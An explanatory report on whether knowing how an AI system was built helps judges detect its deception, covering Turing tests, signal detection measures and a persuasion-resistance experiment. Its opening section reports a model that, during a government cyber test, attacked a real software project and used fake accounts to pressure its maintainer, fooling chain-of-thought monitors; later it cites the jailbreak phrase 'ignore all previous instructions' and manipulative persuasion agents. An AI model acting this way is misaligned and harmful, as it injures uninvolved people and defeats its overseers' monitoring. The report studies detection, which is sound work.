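# Does knowing how an AI system was built help a judge detect its deception?

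## What a judge can know about a system, and how detection is measured

An AI system deceives when its behaviour tends to produce false beliefs in others and serves a goal that the system pursues or that its training pushed it towards. Deception detection is the task of deciding whether an AI system is deceiving the people who deal with it. The judge is the person or other AI model that makes this decision.

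Some judges understand language models in general, some know what a particular model was trained on, and some built the model they are judging. Knowing more could plausibly help a judge detect deception, but a person can know a lot about how a system works without being any better at telling when it misleads. People who build a system also expect it to work, and may lose money or standing if it does not. No known experiment has compared judges with each kind of knowledge on the same deceptive and honest cases. The available evidence is indirect and comes from studies of people spotting machine-written text, audits of models with planted faults, software testing, and research on bias in experts.

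### Two readings of one transcript

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to approve it. In its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts, it called the people it was attacking "personas" and treated them as part of the simulation.

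AISI, which had not trained the model and had to work from the outside, investigated whether that was an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during a long task, adding statements that suggested the maintainer was a real person. They then either let the model carry on, with simulated replies in place of the real internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer. After about four additions, the model, when asked, answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When left to carry on, it still attacked in every sample after sixteen additions, and in 3 samples of 25 even when the summary contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". AISI's researchers concluded that the model had probably engaged in motivated reasoning, reaching whatever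 conclusion let it finish the task. They suspected that training had favoured task completion, but called their evidence indirect because they lacked information about the training process.

Anthropic had that information. In September 2026 it published a study of similar incidents from its own testing, one of which also involved Mythos 5. Its staff read the model's internal activity and searched the training data for the origin of the biased reasoning, a search no outsider could have run. They found no single root cause, but adding certain training exercises reduced the behaviour. In July, however, the company had publicly given the charitable explanation that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, writing that it had relied too much on the model's statements about its own beliefs, which it attributed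 to the hurry to disclose. Outsiders in the same hurry might have made the same mistake, so the episode is only weak evidence that builders are lenient. It does show that a builder with full access to a system can still misinterpret its behaviour at first.

AISI and Anthropic shared findings on the AISI transcript and agreed about most of it. They disagreed about why Anthropic's newer models behave better, as the news site XenoSpectrum noted in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In AISI's simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of samples and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models noticed the test. Anthropic knows what changed in the training, but it also has an interest in the change having worked. It is very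 hard for outsiders to tell how much that knowledge and that interest each shaped its interpretation.

### What training puts into a model

Knowing an AI system's architecture, which people often describe as the advantage of a judge like Anthropic, means knowing only part of the system. A language model is a network of simple calculating units, and its architecture is the plan of that network: how many layers it has, how wide they are, and how information passes between them. The plan doesn't specify the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training.

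In pretraining, the developer has the network predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, and adjusts the weights to make the right continuation more likely. The resulting network can continue almost any text, true or false. Fine-tuning is further training on smaller and more carefully chosen material, which turns the network into an assistant with a recognisable manner. Much of it now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from an automatic test if the task is coding, but for conversation it often comes from a reward model, a separate network trained on people's ratings to predict which answers they would prefer. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes while it handles a particular input, so they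 change with every word, whereas the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next.

Two models with the same architecture can differ greatly in honesty. If the raters whose preferences were used to train a reward model preferred answers that agreed with them, training will have pushed the assistant towards agreeing with people, and the architecture would not show this. So most of the information a judge of deception would want is in the training data and the rewards.

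### Five kinds of knowledge

"Expertise about the architecture" therefore bundles together at least five things, and a judge can have some without the others.

General knowledge is an understanding of how language models are generally built and trained, without facts about the specific model being judged. A judge who has it would know, for instance, that a chain of thought may leave out some of the factors that led to an answer.

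Familiarity from use is what people learn from months of talking to chatbots. A heavy user may be good at recognizing machine prose without knowing what a reward model is. The evidence that this familiarity helps is weak. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) had people pick out human or machine answers, with the machine answers coming from two generations of GPT models. More frequent chatbot use was associated with better discrimination in one of the four conditions and made no clear difference in the other three. Participants reported their own use, so the one positive result may reflect some other trait of people who use chatbots a lot.

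System-specific knowledge consists of facts about the model being judged, such as its architecture, training data and reward signals. A judge can learn some of these facts from documents, without using the model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They are from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, so they clearly have general knowledge, but their review relied solely on the developer's written report, and the developer could veto the review's publication.

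White-box access is the ability to inspect or change a model's weights and activations. It is more like a tool than knowledge, and someone has to know how to use it. Black-box access allows a judge only to send inputs and read outputs. Real arrangements often fall in between. AISI, for example, could run the model with its cyber safeguards off and read its full reasoning, but knew little about how Anthropic had trained it.

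The last of the five is being an insider, which means having helped build the system or working for its developer. Insiders tend to have much of the other four as well, which is why people treat the five as one. Being an insider in itself adds ties to the developer and the system, including colleagues, a career, perhaps shares, and past decisions that the verdict may vindicate or discredit.

A judge's knowledge of a system can be separate from the judge's relationship to the company that built it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like that of employees, to close the gap between what evaluators understand and what the company understands. It lists expertise and independence as separate requirements, and the independence requirement rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company. This kind of arrangement gives a judge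 most of what an insider knows without at least the financial stake. Conversely, an employee in the sales department has the stake but may know nothing about the training. More access does not guarantee a clear verdict, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) dealt with the speed of research, not deception, but it shows the difficulty. METR's researchers had high access, yet much of the confidential evidence still allowed several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were just as uncertain about how to interpret it as a whole.

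This makes a simple comparison of builders with outsiders hard to interpret. If the builders did better, any of the five could be the reason. If the two groups did equally well, the builders' knowledge might still have helped them, while having a stake hurt them by the same amount.

### Four things to detect

"Detecting deception" also covers several tasks. A judge may be trying to tell whether a machine is passing as a human, whether a statement is false or misleading, whether a system is being sycophantic, or whether it has a hidden objective.

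Spotting a machine that passes as human means identifying where a text came from. The cues that separate the two sources (typing errors, punctuation, length) don't indicate honesty, because both machines and people can tell the truth or lie. Readers can also miss these cues even when they are clear. The skill doesn't help when all the text comes from machines, as in *RogueAI* (2026), where players talked with two AI agents and had to work out which one was deceiving them. They were right 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple statistical rule fitted afterwards to four surface features reached 75.6%. Its most useful feature was how often an agent answered with questions, followed by how often it hedged. These are signs of evasiveness, which somebody good at noticing machine-like prose has no special reason to watch for.

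To catch a false or misleading statement, a judge mostly needs to know the subject. A pharmacist can see that a dose is wrong without knowing anything about the program that suggested it. But a false statement may be an error, so the judge needs more than the falsehood to say that the system deceived anyone.

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. A sycophantic reply can consist entirely of true sentences, selected to please. One flattering reply is weak evidence of sycophancy, because the praise may be deserved. Sycophancy becomes evident when a system gives opposite answers to the same question from people with opposite views. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that behavioural measures easily detect sycophancy, so they exclude it from the deception they most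 want to detect.

The detection target is strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to bring something about. A hidden objective, meaning a goal that the developers did not intend and the system does not disclose, would typically need this kind of deception to stay hidden. Each output may look fine by itself, so the judge has to infer the system's beliefs and goals. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from the study of animals to show how hard that is. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and cannot do otherwise. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have a theory about its owner's beliefs, or may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. To tell the dog's case from the player's, an observer has to change what the audience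 appears to believe and see whether the behaviour changes too.

A language model instructed to play a deceptive character may only be following its instructions. A prompt can also alter what a model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts what it said elsewhere may be honest in its context. In the Mythos 5 transcript, the fake accounts deceived the maintainer on any reasonable definition. It is much harder to tell whether the model "believed" its own statement that the maintainer was simulated. AISI's edited summaries are the kind of controlled variation that Smith and colleagues recommend for investigating that question. They also warn that a detector that works perfectly on strategic deception might still miss deceptive behaviour that is closer to a reflex, and the same applies to human judges.

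### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a study tests one kind of knowledge about one target and reports that the informed judges caught more deceptions. The judges may have become better at telling deceptive cases from honest ones, or they may have become more willing to call any case deceptive. Signal detection theory separates these two effects.

The theory treats each case as giving the judge some amount of evidence for deception, and the judge raises an alarm when the evidence passes a threshold. The hit rate H is the share of deceptive cases that the judge flags. The false-alarm rate F is the share of honest cases that the judge flags wrongly. Using the standard formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) also applies to the decisions of language models,

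d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.20) is about −0.84. Sensitivity, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the evidence from deceptive cases and the evidence from honest ones, measured in units of their spread. A judge who guesses has a d′ of zero. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A negative c belongs to a suspicious judge, and a positive c to one who needs a lot of convincing.

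Suppose two judges each read 100 deceptive and 100 honest transcripts. Judge A flags 80 of the deceptive ones and 40 of the honest ones, while Judge B flags 60 and 20. Both have a d′ of about 1.10 (0.84 + 0.25 for A, 0.25 + 0.84 for B), and both classify 140 of the 200 transcripts correctly, or 70%. They differ only in their criterion, which is about −0.29 for A and +0.29 for B, because A flags transcripts more readily. If either judge compared one deceptive transcript with one honest one, the deceptive one would look more suspicious about 78% of the time.

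Suppose B takes a course on how AI systems deceive and then judges as A does. B catches 20 more deceptions than before, which will feel like learning, but also flags 20 more honest transcripts as deceptive. The course has lowered c and left d′ unchanged. A lower threshold can still be the right choice where a missed deception does much more harm than an hour of needless checking, but any judge can make that choice without knowing anything about the system.

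Research on lies between people suggests that the distinction matters in practice. According to the review in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people are poor at detecting lies and tend to believe what they hear, and professional experience, such as a police officer's, does not significantly improve their detection rate. Structured methods, such as scoring a statement for particular kinds of detail or planning an interview around the evidence, can raise accuracy to around 70%. This hints that knowing what to look for helps more than years on the job, though the findings are about human liars and may not carry over to language models.

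An experimenter can also move the criterion on purpose. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of language models judging whether texts were machine-written, included a sentence stating that 20, 50 or 80% of the texts came from AI. If the theory fits, this should change how readily the judge answers "AI" but not the judge's sensitivity. Telling a judge that a model "may be deceptive" is a vaguer version of the same manipulation, so a study that tells only its expert group can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of expertise.

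When judges choose which of two texts is suspect, as in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, c measures a lean towards the first or second position rather than general suspicion. A more serious limit is that H and F can be calculated only from cases whose true status is known. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack such cases for strategic deception because nobody can label them with confidence. In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a known defect and other teams, not told of it, try to find it. This partly solves the problem because the organisers know which defect is present, but it remains unclear whether a planted defect resembles one that arises by itself.

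### When deception is rare

Experiments usually mix deceptive and honest cases in equal numbers, but deployed systems presumably do not. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 transcripts are deceptive, a base rate of 2%. Judge A catches 16 of them and flags 392 honest ones, so about 4% of A's alarms are correct. Judge B catches 12 and flags 196 honest ones, so about 6% are correct. The table adds two hypothetical judges who each flag only 1% of honest transcripts. Judge C has the same sensitivity as A and B, and judge D has twice that sensitivity.

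| Judge | H | F | d′ | c | Alarms per 1,000 cases | Correct alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.10 | −0.29 | 408 | 16 | 4% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | +0.29 | 208 | 12 | 6% |
| C | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.10 | +1.78 | 12 | 2 | 18% |
| D | 0.45 | 0.01 | 2.19 | +1.23 | 19 | 9 | 48% |

C's alarms are right more often than A's or B's, but C misses 18 out of 20 deceptions. Only D catches a fair share of the deceptions with alarms that are right about half the time. Accuracy alone doesn't show these differences. At a base rate of 2%, A is right in about 60% of cases and B in about 80%, while a judge who never raises an alarm is right in 98%.

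False alarms become a bigger problem at the scale on which developers work. Anthropic searched for more incidents like its first three by scanning roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found four incidents of that severity, all of which the company already knew about. A reviewer with a 1% false-alarm rate would have produced about 92,000 false alarms on the flagged transcripts.

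### How knowledge could help or hurt

Knowledge of a system could raise sensitivity by helping a judge decide where to look. A judge who knows that a reward model favoured agreement will test for flattery first, and one who knows what was in the training data can search it for the source of an odd habit. Knowledge could also rule out explanations. AISI had two possible explanations for why newer models attacked less, and facts about the training might have eliminated one. With white-box access, a judge may also find evidence in the activations that is absent from the outputs. In its own incidents, Anthropic found what it called weak signs that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state.

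The same resources can also hurt detection, because more material gives a judge more to be distracted by, and some of it misleads. In Anthropic's own testing, automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A monitor given only the model's actions would not have seen that reasoning. A builder may also read an ambiguous transcript as evidence that the design works, because they know what it is supposed to do. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. In the terms above, that builder has a high criterion for judging their own system deceptive, though perhaps an ordinary one for other systems.

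Wanting a result that favours the developer could raise a judge's criterion in the same way, or lead the judge to stop searching before the awkward cases turn up. But an auditor who is known for finding faults, or who works for a competitor, has a stake in the opposite verdict and would probably err towards judge A.

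## Telling machine-written text from human text

Most of the direct evidence on whether understanding language models makes someone a better judge of them comes from the Turing test. In this test, which Alan Turing described in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with unseen partners and tries to work out which is a machine. Turing wanted to learn about the machine, but researchers can also use the test to study the interrogators, by asking what they know about language models and checking whether those who know more are right more often.

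### Three Turing tests

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who began this work at the University of California San Diego, have run Turing tests on successive models three times. Those models are now outdated, and OpenAI has retired even GPT-4.5, the most convincing of them.

Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a Turing test on a public website. Each interrogator chatted with one partner for up to five minutes, then decided whether it was a person or a program. The 1,979 participants completed 6,845 games, of which Jones and Bergen analysed 4,730. They excluded nearly all the others because the interrogator had met programs in three consecutive games and might have come to expect one. The most successful version of GPT-4, instructed to play a laconic young person with poor spelling, passed as human in 49.7% of its games, compared with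 66% for real people.

Interrogators who said they knew more about language models were right more often (test statistic z = 2.59, p = 0.012). If knowledge made no difference, a link at least this strong would turn up in about one in 80 studies. How often interrogators used chatbots did not predict their accuracy.

The result is weaker than it looks. The witness was a program in 83% of the analysed games, so an interrogator who called everyone a machine would have been right 83% of the time, and learning about language models may simply make people more suspicious. In an appendix, Jones and Bergen repeated the analysis with d′, a measure that suspicion alone shouldn't raise, and the effect of knowledge was no longer significant (p > 0.1). This test is also inconclusive, because 47% of participants played only once, and d′ isn't meaningful for someone who has met only a program or only a person.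 The difference was also mostly between people who claimed no knowledge and people who claimed some, so it is hardly evidence about experts. Finally, the researchers tested at least five traits, including knowledge. With five tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value as low as 0.012 is about 6%.

Jones and Bergen (2024) then tested the prediction more strictly in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They preregistered the study, putting the prediction and the planned analysis on record in advance. They paid 402 people to interrogate one randomly assigned witness each, which was GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5, a person, or ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, real people 67% and ELIZA 22%. Participants' self-rated familiarity with how language models work, measured on a four-point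 scale, had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.869), and neither did their chatbot use.

The third study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), returned to Turing's original arrangement, in which the interrogator talks to a person and a program at the same time and has to pick the person. This removes the problem of suspicion, because doubting both doesn't help the interrogator choose between them. Two groups, 126 students and 158 paid online participants, played 1,023 games. When GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang, interrogators picked it as the human in 73% of games, compared with 36% without that persona. Neither self-rated knowledge of language models nor frequency of chatbot use had a consistent effect on accuracy across the two groups.

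The effect of 2023 may not have returned because the AI witnesses in 2024 were better disguised. Many interrogators in 2023 faced GPT-3.5 or clumsier versions of GPT-4, which someone with a little knowledge might have caught. This explanation could be tested with existing data, because the GPT-4 witness of 2024 used nearly the same prompt as the best one of 2023. If it is right, knowledge should have made little difference in the 855 games that the best version played in 2023. The same data could also be used to test whether suspicion produced the effect. If knowledgeable interrogators were just more suspicious, they should have done worse than others when the witness was a person.

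Chance is another possible explanation. If half of the 402 interrogators in 2024 were knowledgeable and each interrogator gave one verdict, even a true gap of ten percentage points between the two halves would have reached significance only about half the time. The null result therefore makes a large advantage unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

People who say they understand language models may be wrong, and existing data cannot correct for this. Most of the 2024 sample also claimed at least some knowledge, so it included few complete novices, the group that had produced most of the difference in 2023. To avoid relying on self-report, a study would have to test what people know about language models or teach a random half of them about the models.

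My reading would be different if any of these studies had set out to recruit people who build language models, but none did.

 None of them did, so the series is evidence about casual understanding, and it suggests that casual understanding adds little in a five-minute chat.

The third study hints at how knowledge could help. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or used "jailbreaks", phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions" that are meant to make a model disregard its instructions. Someone who knows that a model receives its persona as text, much as it receives the conversation, has a reason to try this. Few interrogators did, and interrogators made small talk in 61% of games. Those who tried jailbreaks may also have been skilled in other ways.

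### What the text contains and what readers extract

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, so they were right 27% of the time. If they had been unable to tell the two witnesses apart, they would have been right half the time. They must have noticed some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

Zhao and colleagues separately measured how much evidence a text contains about its source and how much of that evidence a reader uses. People and GPT models had answered questions about short stories involving irony, persuasion or misunderstanding. The researchers kept only correct answers and paired each machine answer with a human one. Each of 3,824 participants then read one story and one pair of answers. Some had to pick the machine's answer and others the human's.

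The researchers measured how much evidence the texts contained by scoring every answer on 12 features, such as length, typing errors, punctuation and redundancy, and training a statistical classifier to predict which answer was the human one. Its accuracy was 0.983 for pairs with GPT-4 and 0.925 for pairs with GPT-5, where guessing would give 0.5. Most of the evidence was in features that any reader can see. The table gives the sensitivity of the judges, including the GPT models, which did the same task as the people.

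| Judge | Source of the machine answers | d′ when picking the machine's answer | d′ when picking the human's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, people lost almost half of their sensitivity in one task and three quarters of it in the other, while the classifier lost six percentage points. People did worse partly because they kept treating length as the sign of a machine. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, but GPT-5's were not, and could be recognized instead by their dense punctuation and lack of typing errors.

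Frequent chatbot users did better than others only when they had to pick GPT-5's answer from each pair. In that task they relied on punctuation and typing errors rather than length, which the others tended to go by. One would expect this if regular exposure keeps a reader's idea of machine prose up to date. But frequent users who had to pick the human answer from the same pairs did no better than anyone else, although the same cues would have worked just as well.

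The classifier had an advantage over every human reader, so the gap between them reflects less poorly on the readers. The researchers trained it on pairs labelled by source, whereas each participant judged only one pair and had no chance to learn from mistakes.

GPT-4 did worse than people in both tasks even though it was judging answers from its own generation of model, so closeness to a system is apparently not enough. When it had to pick the human answer, it did much worse than chance because it took longer answers to be human, and the longer ones were typically GPT-4's. A judge can also evidently do well without correctly explaining how it decides. GPT-5 was an excellent judge, but its explanations listed detail and readability as signs of a machine, while in practice it tended to attribute detailed, readable answers to people.

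### Five readers and 300 articles

Some people do far better than the participants in these experiments. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid readers to sort 300 English non-fiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and language models wrote the other half from the same headlines. The majority vote of five readers who often used AI for writing work was wrong about one article. The researchers had paraphrased some of the machine articles to hide their origin. For the last batch, they gave OpenAI's o1-Pro model a list of giveaways to avoid, compiled from the five readers' notes. The majority vote was still right about every article in that batch.

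Four other readers, who used AI rarely, never or only for tasks other than writing, judged the first 60 articles. They flagged 56.7% of the machine articles and 51.7% of the human ones as machine-written, a d′ of about 0.1. On the same articles, the five readers flagged an average of 92.7% of the machine articles and 4.0% of the human ones, a d′ above 3. The weaker readers were nearly as confident as the stronger ones, averaging 4.03 on a five-point scale compared with 4.39.

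However, Russell and colleagues had selected the five for accuracy. They first tested five readers of mixed backgrounds, one of whom edited AI text every day and got almost everything right. They then recruited ten similar people, all frequent AI users with a professional background in writing or editing and experience of editing AI text. These ten judged five articles that had fooled most of the first group. Those who got at least four right then needed 90% on the full set of 60 articles. Four passed, and they joined the accurate reader from the first group to make up the five.

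Six people with the right background fell short, though on a hard test. One of the four weak readers also used AI daily, for work in finance, which suggests that frequent use is not enough without attention to the writing. The screening does not explain away the main result, because the five read 240 of the 300 articles after they were selected. Such readers clearly exist, but we cannot estimate from the study how many heavy users are like them.

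The five readers cited vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, more than any other clue. They watched for words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". They cited sentence structure in 36%, including the habit of listing exactly three things. About a fifth of the explanations mentioned quotations, which in machine articles tended to sound like the surrounding text. The weak readers wrongly took any fancy word as a sign of machine writing, and they expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse is true.

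Even the strong readers' cues could fail when the model changed. One of the five, who treated informal language as a sign of a human author, caught 93% of the paraphrased articles from GPT-4o, then 17% of those from o1-Pro, and none in the last batch. Another, who had never used Anthropic's Claude, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles as machine-written in the batch that included Claude's. Three others who were also new to Claude caught nearly all of its articles, so the skill does carry over between models, but not reliably for everyone.

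### Practice and theory

None of these cues requires a reader to know how a language model works. In the first batch, 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's contained a person called Emily or Sarah. Nobody could work that out from a model's architecture or training method. Jones and Bergen (2023) used theory to suggest something vaguer, that a system trained to produce likely continuations and then fine-tuned to avoid controversy might sound generic. An editor who has corrected hundreds of machine drafts knows which words that generic prose contains.

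Such an editor has also always known which drafts came from a machine. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested how much that information matters. They showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and after each pair told a randomly chosen group whether they had identified the machine's passage correctly. That group became more accurate and better at judging its own accuracy. Participants without feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident. Nobody taught either group about language models or pointed out cues.

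Milička and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which training readers with examples produced a significant improvement, but giving them written advice about cues did not. They mention another study, however, in which feedback made no difference.

The 2023 Turing test provides similar evidence. The website revealed the witness's identity after every game, and interrogators became more accurate the more they played. They improved with both programs (z = 7.15) and people (z = 2.52). Growing suspicion could not have produced both gains, because it would have made interrogators mistake more people for programs. Some of the improvement may have come from recognising a persona they had met before, which would not help against a new one.

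These results suggest that practice with known examples helps more than knowing how a system was built, at least for recognising machine prose. Such knowledge might still help a reader learn faster from examples, or notice when a new model has made old cues useless, but none of these studies tested that.

### Expertise or suspicion?

Expertise appears to be more closely linked to accuracy in a study of news items. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked 1,054 people to rate news items on two sliders, one from human to machine-written and the other from legitimate to fake. Overall, participants rated human and machine items similarly (p = 0.38). Yet self-reported "domain expertise" correlated with accuracy about the source at r = 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

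The expertise in question was familiarity with fake news, not with AI. About 98% of the items came from language models, so a reader made wary by fake news would have called most items machine-made and been right. Loth and colleagues found a group of "Skeptics" who gave every item low ratings regardless of its origin, which in this report's terms is a difference in criterion. The shortage of human-written items also weakens the finding that people cannot tell the sources apart. If the 2,318 judgments were split in the same proportion as the items, fewer than 50 concerned human writing. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, since 1,054 people who each rated at least five items would have produced more than 5,000 judgments. The correlation is therefore poor evidence that any kind of expertise improves sensitivity.

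### A lie about the speaker

A judge who recognises a machine's style learns only who wrote the text. The Turing test does involve deception. Jones calls it "a game about lying for the models" in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, and a program that poses as a slangy young person is trying to create a false belief to achieve a goal set by its prompt. But this lie is about what the speaker is, so the speaker's style is evidence against it. When a model misreports the result of a test it has run, there is no reason to expect its telltale vocabulary and punctuation to differ from those of an honest report, and an auditor already knows that a machine wrote both. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, every answer was correct, so a judge could have earned a perfect score without seeing a false statement.

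How people learned to recognise machine-written text may matter more for detecting deception than the skill itself. Readers improved by seeing many texts whose source they knew, and these are easy to produce because anyone can have a model write one. Confidently labelled cases of strategic deception are scarce, as Smith and colleagues argue, so a judge has little to practise on. Auditing games supply some by planting defects in models. Because practice is so limited, knowing how a model was trained could help a judge of deception more than it helps a reader who looks for telltale words such as "testament".

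## Resisting persuasion, flattery and misleading explanations

The Turing tests relied on what people said they already knew about language models. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) taught a randomly chosen half of their participants how developers train a language model, then tested whether a persuasive AI had less success with that half. This comes closer to a causal test of whether general knowledge helps than any of the Turing tests.

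### Fifteen minutes as a language model

The tutorial, LLMimic, takes about 15 minutes and has participants play the role of a model in training. In the pretraining stage, they pick the next word from several candidates. In the fine-tuning stage, they answer questions by imitating example answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they choose the better of two acceptable replies and a reward model scores the choice. A display shows the error or the reward changing after each answer. The control group watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI.

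The 274 participants, all US residents, then each interacted with one of three agents built on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children. Another tried to get money by any means and for no particular cause, a task OpenAI had designed to measure manipulation. The third helped the participant book a hotel and promoted certain hotels as "Featured". Participants knew they would not pay anything, but the researchers asked them to act as if they would.

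Persuasion counted as successful if the participant agreed to pay or chose the promoted hotel. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, the odds of success were 42% lower in the LLMimic group (odds ratio 0.58, p = 0.045). The odds are the chance of being persuaded divided by the chance of not being persuaded, and a ratio of 1 would mean the tutorial made no difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.99, so the true effect could be large or close to zero.

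| Agent's aim | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Donation to a charity | 41 of 54 (75.9%) | 36 of 52 (69.2%) |
| Money for no cause | 11 of 34 (32.4%) | 11 of 42 (26.2%) |
| Booking a promoted hotel | 27 of 45 (60.0%) | 21 of 47 (44.7%) |
| All three | 79 of 133 (59.4%) | 68 of 141 (48.2%) |

The agents did worse with the LLMimic group in all three scenarios, but none of the differences is statistically significant on its own. The difference was smallest, about six percentage points, for the agent that most resembled a fraudster.

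Participants who already considered themselves experienced with AI were not clearly harder to persuade. Each step up a seven-level scale of AI expertise was associated with an odds ratio of 0.85 (interval 0.61 to 1.16). This estimate is too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a substantial one. Casual and advanced users are three steps apart, and three steps at 0.85 multiply to about 0.6, which is roughly the effect of the tutorial. Most of the scale also measures what people do with AI, such as chatting or coding, rather than what they understand about it. Only two of the 274 participants were AI professionals, so the result has no bearing on people who build models.

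### What the tutorial taught

LLMimic taught participants about persuasion as well as how models are trained, so its results don't establish that knowledge of training protects people from being manipulated by models. The pretraining stage included examples of manipulative language. In the fine-tuning stage, participants produced persuasive messages about losing weight, using appeals to logic and credibility, and the last stage demonstrated emotional appeals and personalisation. The control group only watched a video about history. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing about training from the effect of learning persuasion tactics, or of doing something active for a quarter of an hour. A control group that learned the same tactics without the account of training would have helped separate the first two.

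Fan and colleagues tested whether the protection came from greater knowledge. The tutorial raised participants' average score on an AI literacy questionnaire from 51.4 to 55.2 out of 70. But people with higher scores were no harder to persuade (p = 0.72), and the researchers found no sign in their statistical model that literacy explained the tutorial's effect. Participants rated their own literacy, so the questionnaire may have missed what they actually learned. The LLMimic group felt much better able to explain how AI is trained, but hardly better able to notice when AI was influencing them (5.53 against 5.42 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.38).

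Experience with persuasion didn't protect people either. Those who often negotiated, sold or promoted ideas at work were more likely to be persuaded, with odds about 22% higher for each step on a seven-point scale. This is only a correlation, and perhaps people who often make requests are more inclined to agree to them. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people who practise a technique will resist it.

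### Discernment or refusal?

The experiment measured compliance, not detection. A participant could recognize the agent's deception and pay anyway, or refuse without suspecting anything. Refusing to donate to Save the Children counted as a success for the tutorial, just as refusing the fraudster did, even though it is not a correct detection of deception.

A rough calculation from the counts in the table suggests that the tutorial made people more willing to refuse to pay but no better at choosing whom to refuse. It treats refusing the agent with no cause as a hit and refusing the charity as a false alarm. The control group had a hit rate of 67.6% and a false-alarm rate of 24.1%, compared with 73.8% and 30.8% in the LLMimic group. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people told the two apart, was 1.16 in the control group and 1.14 in the LLMimic group. The criterion (c) was 0.12 in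 the control group and −0.07 in the LLMimic group, where a lower value means a greater readiness to refuse.

Each cell has so few people that the 95% interval for the change in d′ runs from about −0.8 to +0.8, so the tutorial could have improved sensitivity a good deal without the experiment detecting it. The change in c is not significant either. The calculation also treats every refusal to give to the charity as a mistake, although someone may have good reasons not to give.

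Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may have built a general resistance, but they also see signs of discernment. Among those who paid, the LLMimic group gave more to the charity than the control group ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the fraudster ($43.18 against $60.82). This is the study's best evidence that people learned to tell the two apart, but it depends on 11 people in each group who paid the fraudster, and on money that nobody had to hand over.

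Participants afterwards rated whether the agent and its information seemed "sincere and genuine", which was the closest the study came to asking directly about deception. The agent with no cause averaged 4.85 out of 7 in the control group and 4.79 in the LLMimic group, practically the same. If the tutorial had helped people recognise manipulation, the rating should have been lower in the LLMimic group. The tutorial also did not lower people's stated trust in AI more than the video did, which is some evidence against the idea that it simply made them suspicious. It may have made them more reluctant to do what a chatbot asks, however honest they thought it was.

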